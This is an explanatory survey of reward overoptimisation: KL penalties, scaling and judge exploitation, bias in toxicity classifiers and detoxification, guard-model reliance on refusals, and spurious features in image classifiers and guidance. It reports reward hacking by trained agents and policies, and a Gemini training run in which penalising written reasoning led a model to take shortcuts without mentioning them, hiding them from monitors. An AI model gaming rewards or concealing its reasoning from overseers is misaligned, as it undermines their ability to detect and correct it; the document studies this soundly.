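Independence is the less plausible assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it probably fails in practice. Length, for example, is correlated with quality, and the correlation can change sign as answers get longer. Even where the theorem holds, it covers only the quality of the answers, not their style. A fixed bonus for lists is about as light-tailed as an error can be, but optimising for it still makes lists more common.

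Experiments give mixed results on how much the penalty helps. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *ARMOR* (2026) found that an ordinary penalty didn't prevent the decline in long training runs at the stage where overoptimisation sets in. One reason is that the divergence hardly grows when a policy drops some of the reference policy's good approaches. Raising β to 1.0 didn't solve the problem, because it penalised every change, including improvements.

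Raychev and colleagues found that the KL penalty mostly made results worse. Across five values of β, the weakest penalty produced the best stories according to their reference judge, with a peak Elo rating of 1,122, against 357 for the strongest. (Elo ratings are calculated from pairwise wins, as in chess.) But the policy with the weakest penalty reached a KL divergence of only about 0.9, so it may never have drifted far enough to need a penalty.

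### Whether a more capable policy exploits a judge more

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) provides the best-known evidence that capability makes exploitation worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in four simulations (traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose and an Atari game) with nine deliberately flawed rewards. For five of the nine, larger networks earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once networks reached a certain size.

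One traffic simulation rewarded the average speed of cars when the real aim was short journeys. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway smoothly, but larger ones parked it on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast and left the car's passengers stuck. The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in nearly all the simulations, so a good correlation at the start did not prevent this kind of failure.

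Gao and colleagues did not find this effect when they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was almost the same.

Two differences between the setups help reconcile these results. First, Pan and colleagues' agents learned from scratch, so a bigger network could learn a strategy that a smaller one never found. A language model starts with a wide range of decent answers, and optimisation mostly reweights them. The multiplier in the exponential formula, exp(δ/β), doesn't depend on the policy's size. Size matters only through what the reference policy already writes and how close training gets to the end point. Second, Pan and colleagues wrote their rewards by hand, and several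 left out part of the true goal, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions.

Newer tests with language models mostly agree with Gao and colleagues. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini gave all three policies similar scores. A stronger panel of judges rated the larger policies higher, but it rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited, and that share grew at a similar rate for all three.

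In other settings, larger models exploited the reward less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hacking declined with scale, though a 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% even with the better of its reward designs. *SpecBench* (2026) found the same trend among coding agents. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the tests they could see, but weak ones failed far more of the hidden tests. The judges in these settings are programs, however, and a strong model can pass their tests by solving the problem, which would not remove a learned judge's bias towards lists.

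The main exception comes from Raychev and colleagues, who trained policies of four sizes against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The two smallest policies were still close to their best at the end of the run, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. With a judge that answered directly, larger policies did better.

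This may mean that larger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner, or the largest policy may just have changed more with each step. Raychev and colleagues compared policies after equal numbers of steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared them at equal KL divergence. The largest policy also reached the highest peak of the four, so early stopping matters more for a large policy, but a large policy isn't a worse choice. The reference judge may also have favoured the policies trained with direct judges, which came out ahead, because it too answers directly. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge, it preferred the direct judge's policy in only 42.

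None of these experiments tests a policy that understands its judge well enough to deceive it. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to break down for such a policy, and one that can write a convincing false proof can deceive a judge in a way that a weaker one can't. A larger judge does seem to help. In Raychev and colleagues' runs with direct judges, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from 1,467 to 1,630, almost as much as doubling the policy's size.

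## Toxicity and safety classifiers as targets

Developers want a low toxicity score, so optimising against a toxicity classifier mostly removes things from a policy's answers, whereas optimising against a reward model mostly adds things, such as lists or extra length. If the classifier treats a harmless word or a dialect as a sign of toxicity, the policy will tend to stop using that word or dialect along with the insults.

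### How harmless text comes to look toxic

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss the articles. People had labelled each comment toxic or non-toxic. Early versions of the classifier gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

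In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing the word was toxic:

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{gay}) = \frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58$$

The last column of the table applies the same calculation to other terms.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
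|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Of the labelled comments containing the word "gay", 58% are toxic, so the word alone is a useful predictor of toxicity. The labels are accurate, since people did use the word in insults. But a classifier can detect a word every time and hostility only imperfectly, much as a reward model can measure length better than quality.

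To test whether the imbalance was the cause, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages to the training data from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. They then tested the retrained classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into fixed templates. The chance that a random toxic sentence outscored a random harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages instead lowered it to 0.946. The gain is small, but the comparison is decent evidence that the imbalance caused at least some of the errors. The problem persisted in the field, though. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which toxicity classifiers predicted that "Some people are gay" was toxic and "Some people are straight" was not.

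Dialect is a harder problem because the labels themselves are in doubt. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. A statistical model estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African-American English. That estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

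Classifiers trained on these labels wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English far more often than tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the variety they associated with white speakers. The first classifier labelled 46% of inoffensive African-American English tweets as offensive, against 9% of inoffensive white-aligned tweets. The second labelled 26% of inoffensive African-American English tweets as abusive, against 4.5% of inoffensive white-aligned tweets. This disparity was not visible in overall accuracy. The first classifier was more accurate on African-American English (94% against 87.5%), presumably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive.

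These error rates take the annotators' labels as correct. Sap and colleagues asked new crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of the workers the tweets' likely dialect. Telling them lowered the average rating of how offensive the African-American English tweets could be to anyone from 0.55 to 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that the workers may have been trying not to seem prejudiced, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the right one, but the ratings did depend on what workers were told. These two tweet collections weren't unusual. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of Twitter data.

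A more capable classifier should help with identity terms, since it could learn to tell "I am a gay man" from an insult. It won't help much with dialect, because if annotators mark harmless African-American English as offensive, a classifier that predicts their labels more accurately will mark it as offensive too.

### How the errors reach a language model

Filtering training documents or finished outputs removes any text that scores above the classifier's threshold, including text that scored high only because it contains the word "gay".

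Steering a model's internal state while it writes takes more explanation. PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models*, applies a classifier's gradient to text, much as classifier guidance does for images. As a language model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every token so far, and its next token depends on the earlier text only through them. PPLM changes these stored numbers, H, by a small amount ΔH before each new token:

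$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here p(a | H + ΔH) is the classifier's probability that the text has the desired attribute a, α is the step size, and γ controls how strongly the gradient is normalised. After three to ten of these steps, the model recalculates the probabilities for the next token and samples one. To detoxify text, the developer uses a toxicity classifier and reverses the direction of the steps. The language model's parameters stay fixed. In the original experiments, a classifier with about a thousand parameters steered the sentiment of text from a language model with 345 million.

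On its own, this procedure soon produces improbable text that scores well on the classifier without having the intended attribute. PPLM therefore also penalises divergence from the unsteered model's predictions and samples each token from a blend of the steered and unsteered probabilities.

PPLM aims to sample from p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x). This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with log p(a | x) as the reward and β = 1. Steering with a biased classifier can therefore suppress identity terms even in harmless sentences. Suppose a classifier gives sentences with the word "gay" a 42% chance of being harmless and other sentences a 90% chance, roughly what the Wikipedia counts imply. Steering then multiplies the odds that the model uses the word by 0.42/0.90, or about 0.47. If the developer steers five times as hard (β = 0.2), the factor is 0.47 to the fifth power, or about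 0.02.

### What detoxification achieved in 2021

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried both kinds of filtering and PPLM on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. To filter the training data, they scored the documents with Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and removed those above a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, 0.1 kept 57%, and 0.05 kept 22%.

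Their output filter was a form of best-of-n. It sampled up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping at the first one that a second classifier scored below 0.01. If none scored that low, it returned the lowest-scoring one. The table gives the chance that Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5.

| Method | No prompt | Toxic prompt | Non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 87% | 44% |
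| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 9% | 63% | 28% |
| Training data filtered at 0.1 | 11% | 56% | 20% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 4% | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 1% | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM | 5% | 76% | 25% |
| All three, with data filtered at 0.05 | 0% | 8% | 1% |

The researchers used Perspective both to filter the training data and to measure the result, so the data-filtering rows might overstate how well the method works. They used a different classifier for the output filter to avoid this. That helps, but both classifiers were trained on online comments and may well share some errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did.

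Human raters also found the text less toxic, which is evidence that these methods did more than game the classifier. At least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations per method, and average human-rated toxicity fell roughly in step with Perspective's scores. In a smaller test with tweets as prompts, filtering the training data at 0.05 lowered the human rating from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for prompts in white-aligned English. With only 100 samples per group, the second drop could be due to chance.

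The classifier became a much worse guide to whatever remained. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, human annotators found far fewer toxic ones than the scores suggested, and after strong detoxification most were false positives. On toxic prompts, the correlation between human ratings and Perspective's scores within this top band dropped from 0.65 to 0.13 when the model had learned from data filtered at 0.05. (With all three methods combined, the band contained just three samples, so the most extreme case says little.)

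Successful detoxification can partly explain why more of the flagged outputs are harmless, because fewer toxic outputs remain to be flagged. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of outputs are toxic, about 19% of the flagged outputs are harmless. If detoxification cuts the toxic share to 0.2%, about 86% of the flagged outputs are harmless, even though the classifier is as accurate as before. A developer who kept optimising at that point would mostly be training the model to avoid harmless outputs that the classifier wrongly flags.

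Those mistakes weren't spread evenly. Before filtering, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all outputs and 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. After filtering at 0.05, it appeared in 30.2% of the outputs scored above 0.5. For "muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The 30.2% means that filtering reduced other flagged outputs by a factor about ten times as large as it did those containing "gay". It doesn't mean that the filtered model wrote the word more often. That makes sense if the word itself raises the score a lot, because outputs containing it will still cross the threshold after the model stops writing insults around it.

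Some of those outputs may still have been harmful. In a rough check of 50 random continuations, one of the researchers judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. One person's reading of 50 texts can't establish these rates, and people often disagree about what is toxic. The annotation instructions, for instance, didn't make clear how to rate sarcasm, or a passage that quotes an insult in order to reject it.

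### Text by and about marginalised groups

False alarms affect more than the measurement. Welbl and colleagues also checked how much filtering had harmed the models, using their loss, the average negative log probability per token that a model assigns to text written by people. A higher loss means the model predicts the text less well.

With training data filtered at a threshold of 0.05, loss rose by 0.17 on the documents Perspective scored as least toxic and by 0.90 on those it scored as most toxic. Overall, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. Training on only 22% of the documents probably caused part of this decline. Annotators noticed hardly any difference in the grammar or coherence of its output.

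The damage from filtering varied by gender and ethnic group. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for women. It also raised the loss more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. The increase was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about any other group, so filtering created a new gap here.

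Filtering widened an existing gap between dialects. The unfiltered model already had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African-American English, against 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English, probably because only 0.07% of C4's documents are in African-American English. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones, and the filtered models' loss increased more on the African-American English tweets.

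A small change in loss doesn't show that a method is harmless, however. Suppose an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model's probability for a document is then at least ε times the original one, so over a document of n tokens the loss per token can rise by at most

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

With ε at one in a hundred million and a document of 100 tokens, that limit is 0.18, so a filter could reject practically every sentence about female actors without raising the loss by more than 0.18. Output filtering showed small and similar increases for all groups in these tests, but this is weak evidence that it treats them equally.

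Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its loss, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The loss therefore rose about twice as much on the tweets that mentioned minority identities.

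The researchers also tested GeDi, which uses a second, smaller language model to reweight each possible next token. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. As the researchers increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. This is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its practical size, because a model with such high perplexity can barely predict the dialect, and few developers would release it.

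Human raters also saw a difference between dialects at ordinary detoxification strengths. Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in African-American English and 50 in white-aligned English, and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with GPT-2's own. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations were consistently worse for the African-American English prompts. The detoxified models tended to change the subject, and raters chose GeDi for staying on topic only half as often on these prompts as on white-aligned ones.

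Xu and colleagues blame correlations in the toxicity data between the toxic label and both the dialect and the identity terms. An alternative explanation, which could account for some of the dialect result, is that any disturbance to a model most degrades its performance on text it already handles poorly. This explains less well the results for identity terms, or Welbl and colleagues' finding about Hispanic Americans, where the model had initially performed well. The same pattern also appeared across methods that have little in common apart from their use of toxicity labels.

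The models in both studies were tiny by 2026 standards and only continued text instead of answering questions, so the studies' percentages may not apply to current assistants. But a classifier with the same errors would push a larger model in the same direction.

### Reinforcement learning with a less biased classifier

If a biased classifier causes the damage, an obvious response is to train a better one. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) did this for a method called Reinforce-Detoxify. Its classifier learned to detect toxicity and also to identify the kind of toxicity and any mention of gender, religion, race or sexual orientation. Training it to label these mentions separately was meant to make it less likely to treat a mention of Muslims, for example, as a sign of toxicity. The classifier's F1 score for toxicity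 detection (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for the same kind of classifier trained on toxicity alone.

They then used its toxicity score as the reward for a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a KL penalty. On toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 20 continuations was toxic fell from 70% to 4%. On prompts about people of various genders, races and religions, it fell from 37–52% to about 2–3%. PPLM achieved much smaller reductions in the same tests.

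It is unclear whether they solved the problem that Xu and Welbl found. Perspective did all the scoring, and its score falls both when a model writes respectfully about a group and when it changes the subject, so the two can't be separated by score alone. The paper's examples suggest that the trained model changed the subject at least sometimes. Given an opening about two Asian girls talking, it continued with film studios and "key players in the project". Given another about an unidentified person's behaviour, it wrote about managing a team's budget. However, the paper prints only five examples, which prove very little.

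Faal and colleagues checked the perplexity of the generated text, which stayed close to the original model's for gender and race but rose from 71 to 95 for religion. This measures how natural the model's own writing looks, not how well the model can still handle text written by members of a group, which is where the earlier damage appeared.

The training also let the policy move far from its starting point. The penalty adjusted itself to allow a KL divergence of 18, and by Gao and colleagues' formula, best-of-n would need about 180 million draws to get that far. But without the penalty, the model produced fragments of news reports and then the same piece of a word over and over. A reward for avoiding toxicity doesn't discourage gibberish, because gibberish isn't toxic.

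### Guard models and refusals

Guard models have a newer version of the identity-term problem, in which the spurious feature is a refusal instead of an identity term. Their training data pairs prompts with responses, each labelled harmful or unharmful. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two widely used collections, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labelled "harmful".

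The imbalance arises because developers often get the unharmful responses in such datasets from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and the harmful ones from models without that training. Even if every label is correct, recognising a refusal is enough to predict the label for half of WildGuardMix's responses to harmful prompts, much as refusal phrases predicted the chosen answer in the safety part of RewardBench2. As a result, a guard model can rely too heavily on refusal language when judging whether a response is harmful.

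A third collection, Aegis2, differs by including 5,200 safe responses, written by a language model, that don't just refuse. Some offer a different kind of help, some explain the possible harm, and others move the conversation to a safer topic. Dixon and colleagues took a similar approach when they added harmless Wikipedia passages containing a suspicious feature, though Aegis2's examples instead lack a reassuring one, refusal. These responses make refusal less necessary as a sign of safety, but they don't supply the missing cases in which a refusal and a harmful label occur together.

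### A penalty on written reasoning

In all these cases, the score depends on text that only partly reveals what developers care about. The text can reveal even less when it is a model's own reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

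Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would have seen only the drop and taken it for progress. The penalty could have this effect whether a learned judge or a fixed rule applied it, because a model can lower the penalty by taking the shortcut without discussing it.

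A model that no longer mentions its shortcuts is a worse failure than one that avoids the word "gay", because developers lose some of the evidence they would use to find those shortcuts. They can find missing words by testing for them, as Welbl and Xu did. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

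## Image generators steered by classifiers and preference models

Classifier guidance, the image counterpart of PPLM, applies a judge's gradient to the picture itself at each sampling step of a diffusion model.

### Diffusion sampling and classifier guidance

To train a diffusion model, developers mix a picture x_0 with random noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

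As the step t increases, α_t falls from 1 to 0, so x_t goes from the clean picture to pure noise. A network learns to predict ε from x_t. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards through the steps. At each step, it uses the network's prediction to compute the mean μ(x_t) of a normal distribution with variance Σ_t, then draws a slightly cleaner picture from that distribution.

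In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol, building on earlier ideas, steered this process towards a chosen class y with a classifier that could read noisy pictures. The method comes from Bayes' rule:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t\mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right and the classifier supplies the second. In practice the sampler shifts the mean of each step:

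$$\mu'(x_t) = \mu(x_t) + s\,\Sigma_t\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The guidance scale s sets how strongly the classifier steers the generator. When s is above 1, the target distribution is proportional to p(x)·p(y|x)^s, which has less variety and more obvious members of the class. This is the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with log p(y|x) as the reward and β = 1/s. Guided sampling only approximates this target. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof that for s other than 1 the guided steps don't generally correspond to any valid probability distribution.

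Nothing in the classifier's term refers to the object itself. If f_i is the classifier's raw score for class i and p_i the resulting probability, then

$$\nabla \log p(y\mid x) = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla f_y - \nabla f_i\big)$$

Suppose the score for "freight car" is the sum of a part that responds to wagons and a part that responds to graffiti. The sampler then follows the gradients of both parts. It may well add graffiti rather than a wagon, because graffiti fits on any wall already in the picture, while a wagon requires a different layout. The weights p_i add up to 1 − p(y), so once the classifier is 99% confident, they total only 0.01 and guidance almost stops. If graffiti alone produced that confidence, guidance will hardly push the sampler towards drawing a wagon.

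### Gradients that raise the score and draw nothing

An attacker can also make an ordinary classifier misclassify a picture by following the gradient to make a change too small for people to notice. A gradient can therefore raise the score for a class without adding anything that looks like that class. Training doesn't prevent this, because the loss depends on the classifier's outputs and not on its gradients. Kawar and colleagues cite a proof that the gradients can change arbitrarily while the loss and accuracy stay the same.

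To fix this, they trained the classifier adversarially. They added diffusion noise to each training picture, altered it along the classifier's gradient until the classifier got it wrong, and then trained the classifier to label the altered picture correctly. They stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, since a full attack on an already noisy picture could overwhelm the classifier early in training. The gradients of such a classifier tend to contain recognisable features of the class.

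Kawar and colleagues compared the two kinds of classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. Precision measures how realistic the generated pictures are, and recall measures how much of the variety in real pictures they cover. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better.

| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
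|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

People shown pairs of pictures also preferred those made with the adversarially trained classifier. But the ordinary classifier had already produced 2.94 of the 3.06 points of improvement in FID, so its gradients were useful. The diffusion model probably helped, because it received the class label and its denoising steps pull pictures back towards natural-looking ones. FID may also overstate the benefit of guidance, because it relies on the features of another image classifier. Kawar and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that guidance works partly as an attack on that classifier.

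Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, studied a more basic failure: most classifiers learn from clean pictures, but guidance applies them to noisy ones. (They call a classifier "robust" if it was trained on noisy pictures, not if it was trained against attacks.) They trained two small classifiers to recognise female faces, one on clean pictures and one on noisy pictures. As noise was added, the accuracy of the clean-trained classifier fell to chance within the first quarter of the diffusion steps, and its gradients changed sharply from one step to the next. Such a classifier can usefully guide only the last part of sampling, when the layout is mostly settled and details remain. Guiding only this part may favour small additions such as graffiti.

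Vaeth and colleagues had the diffusion model estimate the finished picture at each step and classified the estimate. This restored high accuracy and made the gradients steadier, though not as steady as those of the noise-trained classifier. They then replaced each gradient with a running average that gave the newest one a weight of 1%. This matched the noise-trained classifier's stability on the less noisy half of the steps. The method needs a lot of extra memory, since the gradient calculation has to pass through the diffusion model as well.

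Both remedies make a classifier's gradient easier to follow, but neither changes what the classifier has learned. If the classifier relies on graffiti as a cue, the remedies help the generator draw graffiti better.

### Where external classifiers remain in use

Most text-to-image models no longer need a separate classifier. Their developers use classifier-free guidance, in which the diffusion model sometimes trains with the caption c removed and so learns to predict noise both with and without it. During sampling, the two predictions combine as

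$$(1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)$$

where w is the strength and ∅ an empty caption. The difference between the two predictions does the work of a classifier's gradient, because p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x). This removes the external judge but not every spurious feature. If most captioned hummingbirds in the training data sit at feeders, a large w could exaggerate the feeders too.

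External classifiers are still useful for steering a generator towards a property it never learned to take as an input. Vaeth and colleagues list protein design, molecular design and explainability as uses. Explainability here means using generated images to find out what a classifier responds to.

### Graffiti for freight cars, water jets for fireboats

Explainability research has produced the clearest pictures of the spurious features a classifier or preference model relies on. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for features that cause a classifier to predict a class when the image contains no example of it.

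Their classifier turns a picture into 2,048 features, and the score for a class is a weighted sum of them. Neuhaus and colleagues multiplied each feature by its weight for the class, then ran principal component analysis on that class's training photographs. This finds the main ways in which the photographs differ, such as whether they contain a bird feeder. The score then splits exactly into one contribution per component:

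$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

For each of the top 128 components, they started from a plain grey image and altered it, within a fixed limit, to maximise that component's contribution. They used an adversarially trained classifier because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise. They then kept the ten components whose images the classifier most confidently assigned to the class.

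A researcher then looked at each generated image, the five training photographs with the largest contribution, and heat maps of the regions responsible. A component counted as spurious if the image mainly showed something other than the class, the photographs consistently contained that thing, and the heat maps fell mostly outside the object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

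The features come from the training photographs. A whole feeder appears in 15% of the hummingbird photographs and part of one in another 15%. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains as fireboats. In photographs of hockey pucks, the puck is often too small to see, and the classifier seems to have learned to recognise the players and the rink instead.

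Neuhaus and colleagues then used guided diffusion to edit photographs. Adding graffiti, but no feature of a freight car, changed the classifier's prediction to "freight car" with high confidence. Adding a water jet did the same for "fireboat", a US flag without a pole for "flagpole", and a printed label for "hard disc".

These edits are slightly weaker evidence about guidance than they look. At each step, the sampler followed a combination of three gradients, each scaled to length 1:

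$$0.1\,g_{\text{class}} - 0.35\,g_{\text{distance}} + 0.05\,g_{\text{spurious}}$$

One term of the objective raises the probability of the class, another keeps the picture close to the original, and a third directly strengthens the chosen spurious component. The edits were therefore optimised for graffiti as well as for the class "freight car". They show that graffiti is enough to raise the class score, but not that guidance by the class score alone would have added it.

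Real photographs support the claim that these features are enough on their own. Neuhaus and colleagues gathered 75 photographs for each of 100 features from a public collection of nine million, all showing the feature without the object. They kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had assigned to the class, so the set can't be used to estimate how often graffiti in general fools a classifier. But the photographs also misled classifiers that weren't used to select them. The chance that a classifier gives a real member of the class a higher probability than a photograph with only the spurious feature should be 1. For ViT-B, a widely used design, it was 0.85 after training on ImageNet alone and 0.92 when training had begun on a larger version of the dataset with many more classes.

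The larger version helps partly because it has separate classes for some spurious features, such as flags and bird feeders. Even so, a classifier can score highly and still rely on a spurious feature. One strong classifier scored 0.93 for "quill" but applied that label to more than 70% of the photographs that showed handwriting and no quill.

The adversarially trained classifier did worst, at 0.63. The comparison is unfair to it because the search used that classifier's own components, and its general accuracy was also low. Still, the result shows that a classifier with legible gradients can rely on the wrong features.

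### Training the generator on a judge's score

Guidance leaves the generator unchanged, but developers can also train it to raise a judge's score. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), which treats each denoising step as a decision. The probability of a finished picture is hard to compute, but each step draws from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy. The update follows

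$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big]$$

and makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. It needs only the score r, so the judge can be a black box. Black and colleagues even used file size as a reward.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRaFT, which also uses the judge's gradient. It backpropagates the score through the judge and the sampling steps to the generator's parameters. Backpropagating through every step made the gradients unstable, and using only the last step gave the best results for the amount of computation used. DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO at optimising an aesthetic score from the nonprofit LAION.

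DDPO and DRaFT both pushed images towards what the LAION score rewards. Training with DDPO turned naturalistic animals into artistic drawings. With DRaFT, images improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring image. Neither objective includes a KL penalty, so such a collapse could occur even if the score were perfect, but which image the model settles on does reflect what the score rewards.

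*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers suspect direct gradient training is more prone to reward hacking. This is plausible, but reinforcement learning reached similar failures without the gradient, so the difference may be mostly that direct gradient methods such as DRaFT fail faster, which gives a developer less time to notice and stop training.

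### What the image judges learned from

The LAION predictor's training data helps explain why it gives artwork high scores. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the 428,632 pictures used to train it, partly through an unlisted video by LAION's founder, who built the predictor alone.

| Source | Share of pictures | Ratings per picture | Who rated them |
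|---|---|---|---|
| Photography competition website | 60% | 210 | The site's members |
| AI-generated pictures | 34% | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| Pictures with logos or text | 6% | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

Black and colleagues say the same predictor was trained on 176,000 ratings. That is almost exactly 1.2 ratings for each of the 146,372 AI-generated pictures, so the figure probably covers only that source. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87% of those ratings, and the documentation for the ratings warns of a lean towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects.

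Members rated each competition photograph against others on the same theme, but the predictor treats the scores as absolute. Photographs on themes such as fear tended to score lower, so the predictor may give gloomy subjects lower scores regardless of quality.

Taylor and colleagues ran the finished predictor on 81,444 artworks, most of them Western and from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. It gave a score of at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, to 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but to only one of 762 works by Picasso and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. The predictor evidently gives high scores to realistic and impressionist painting, which is consistent with the drift that Black and colleagues saw. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, were trained on pictures that this predictor had selected, so a developer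 who later trains such a model on the same score applies the preference for these styles a second time.

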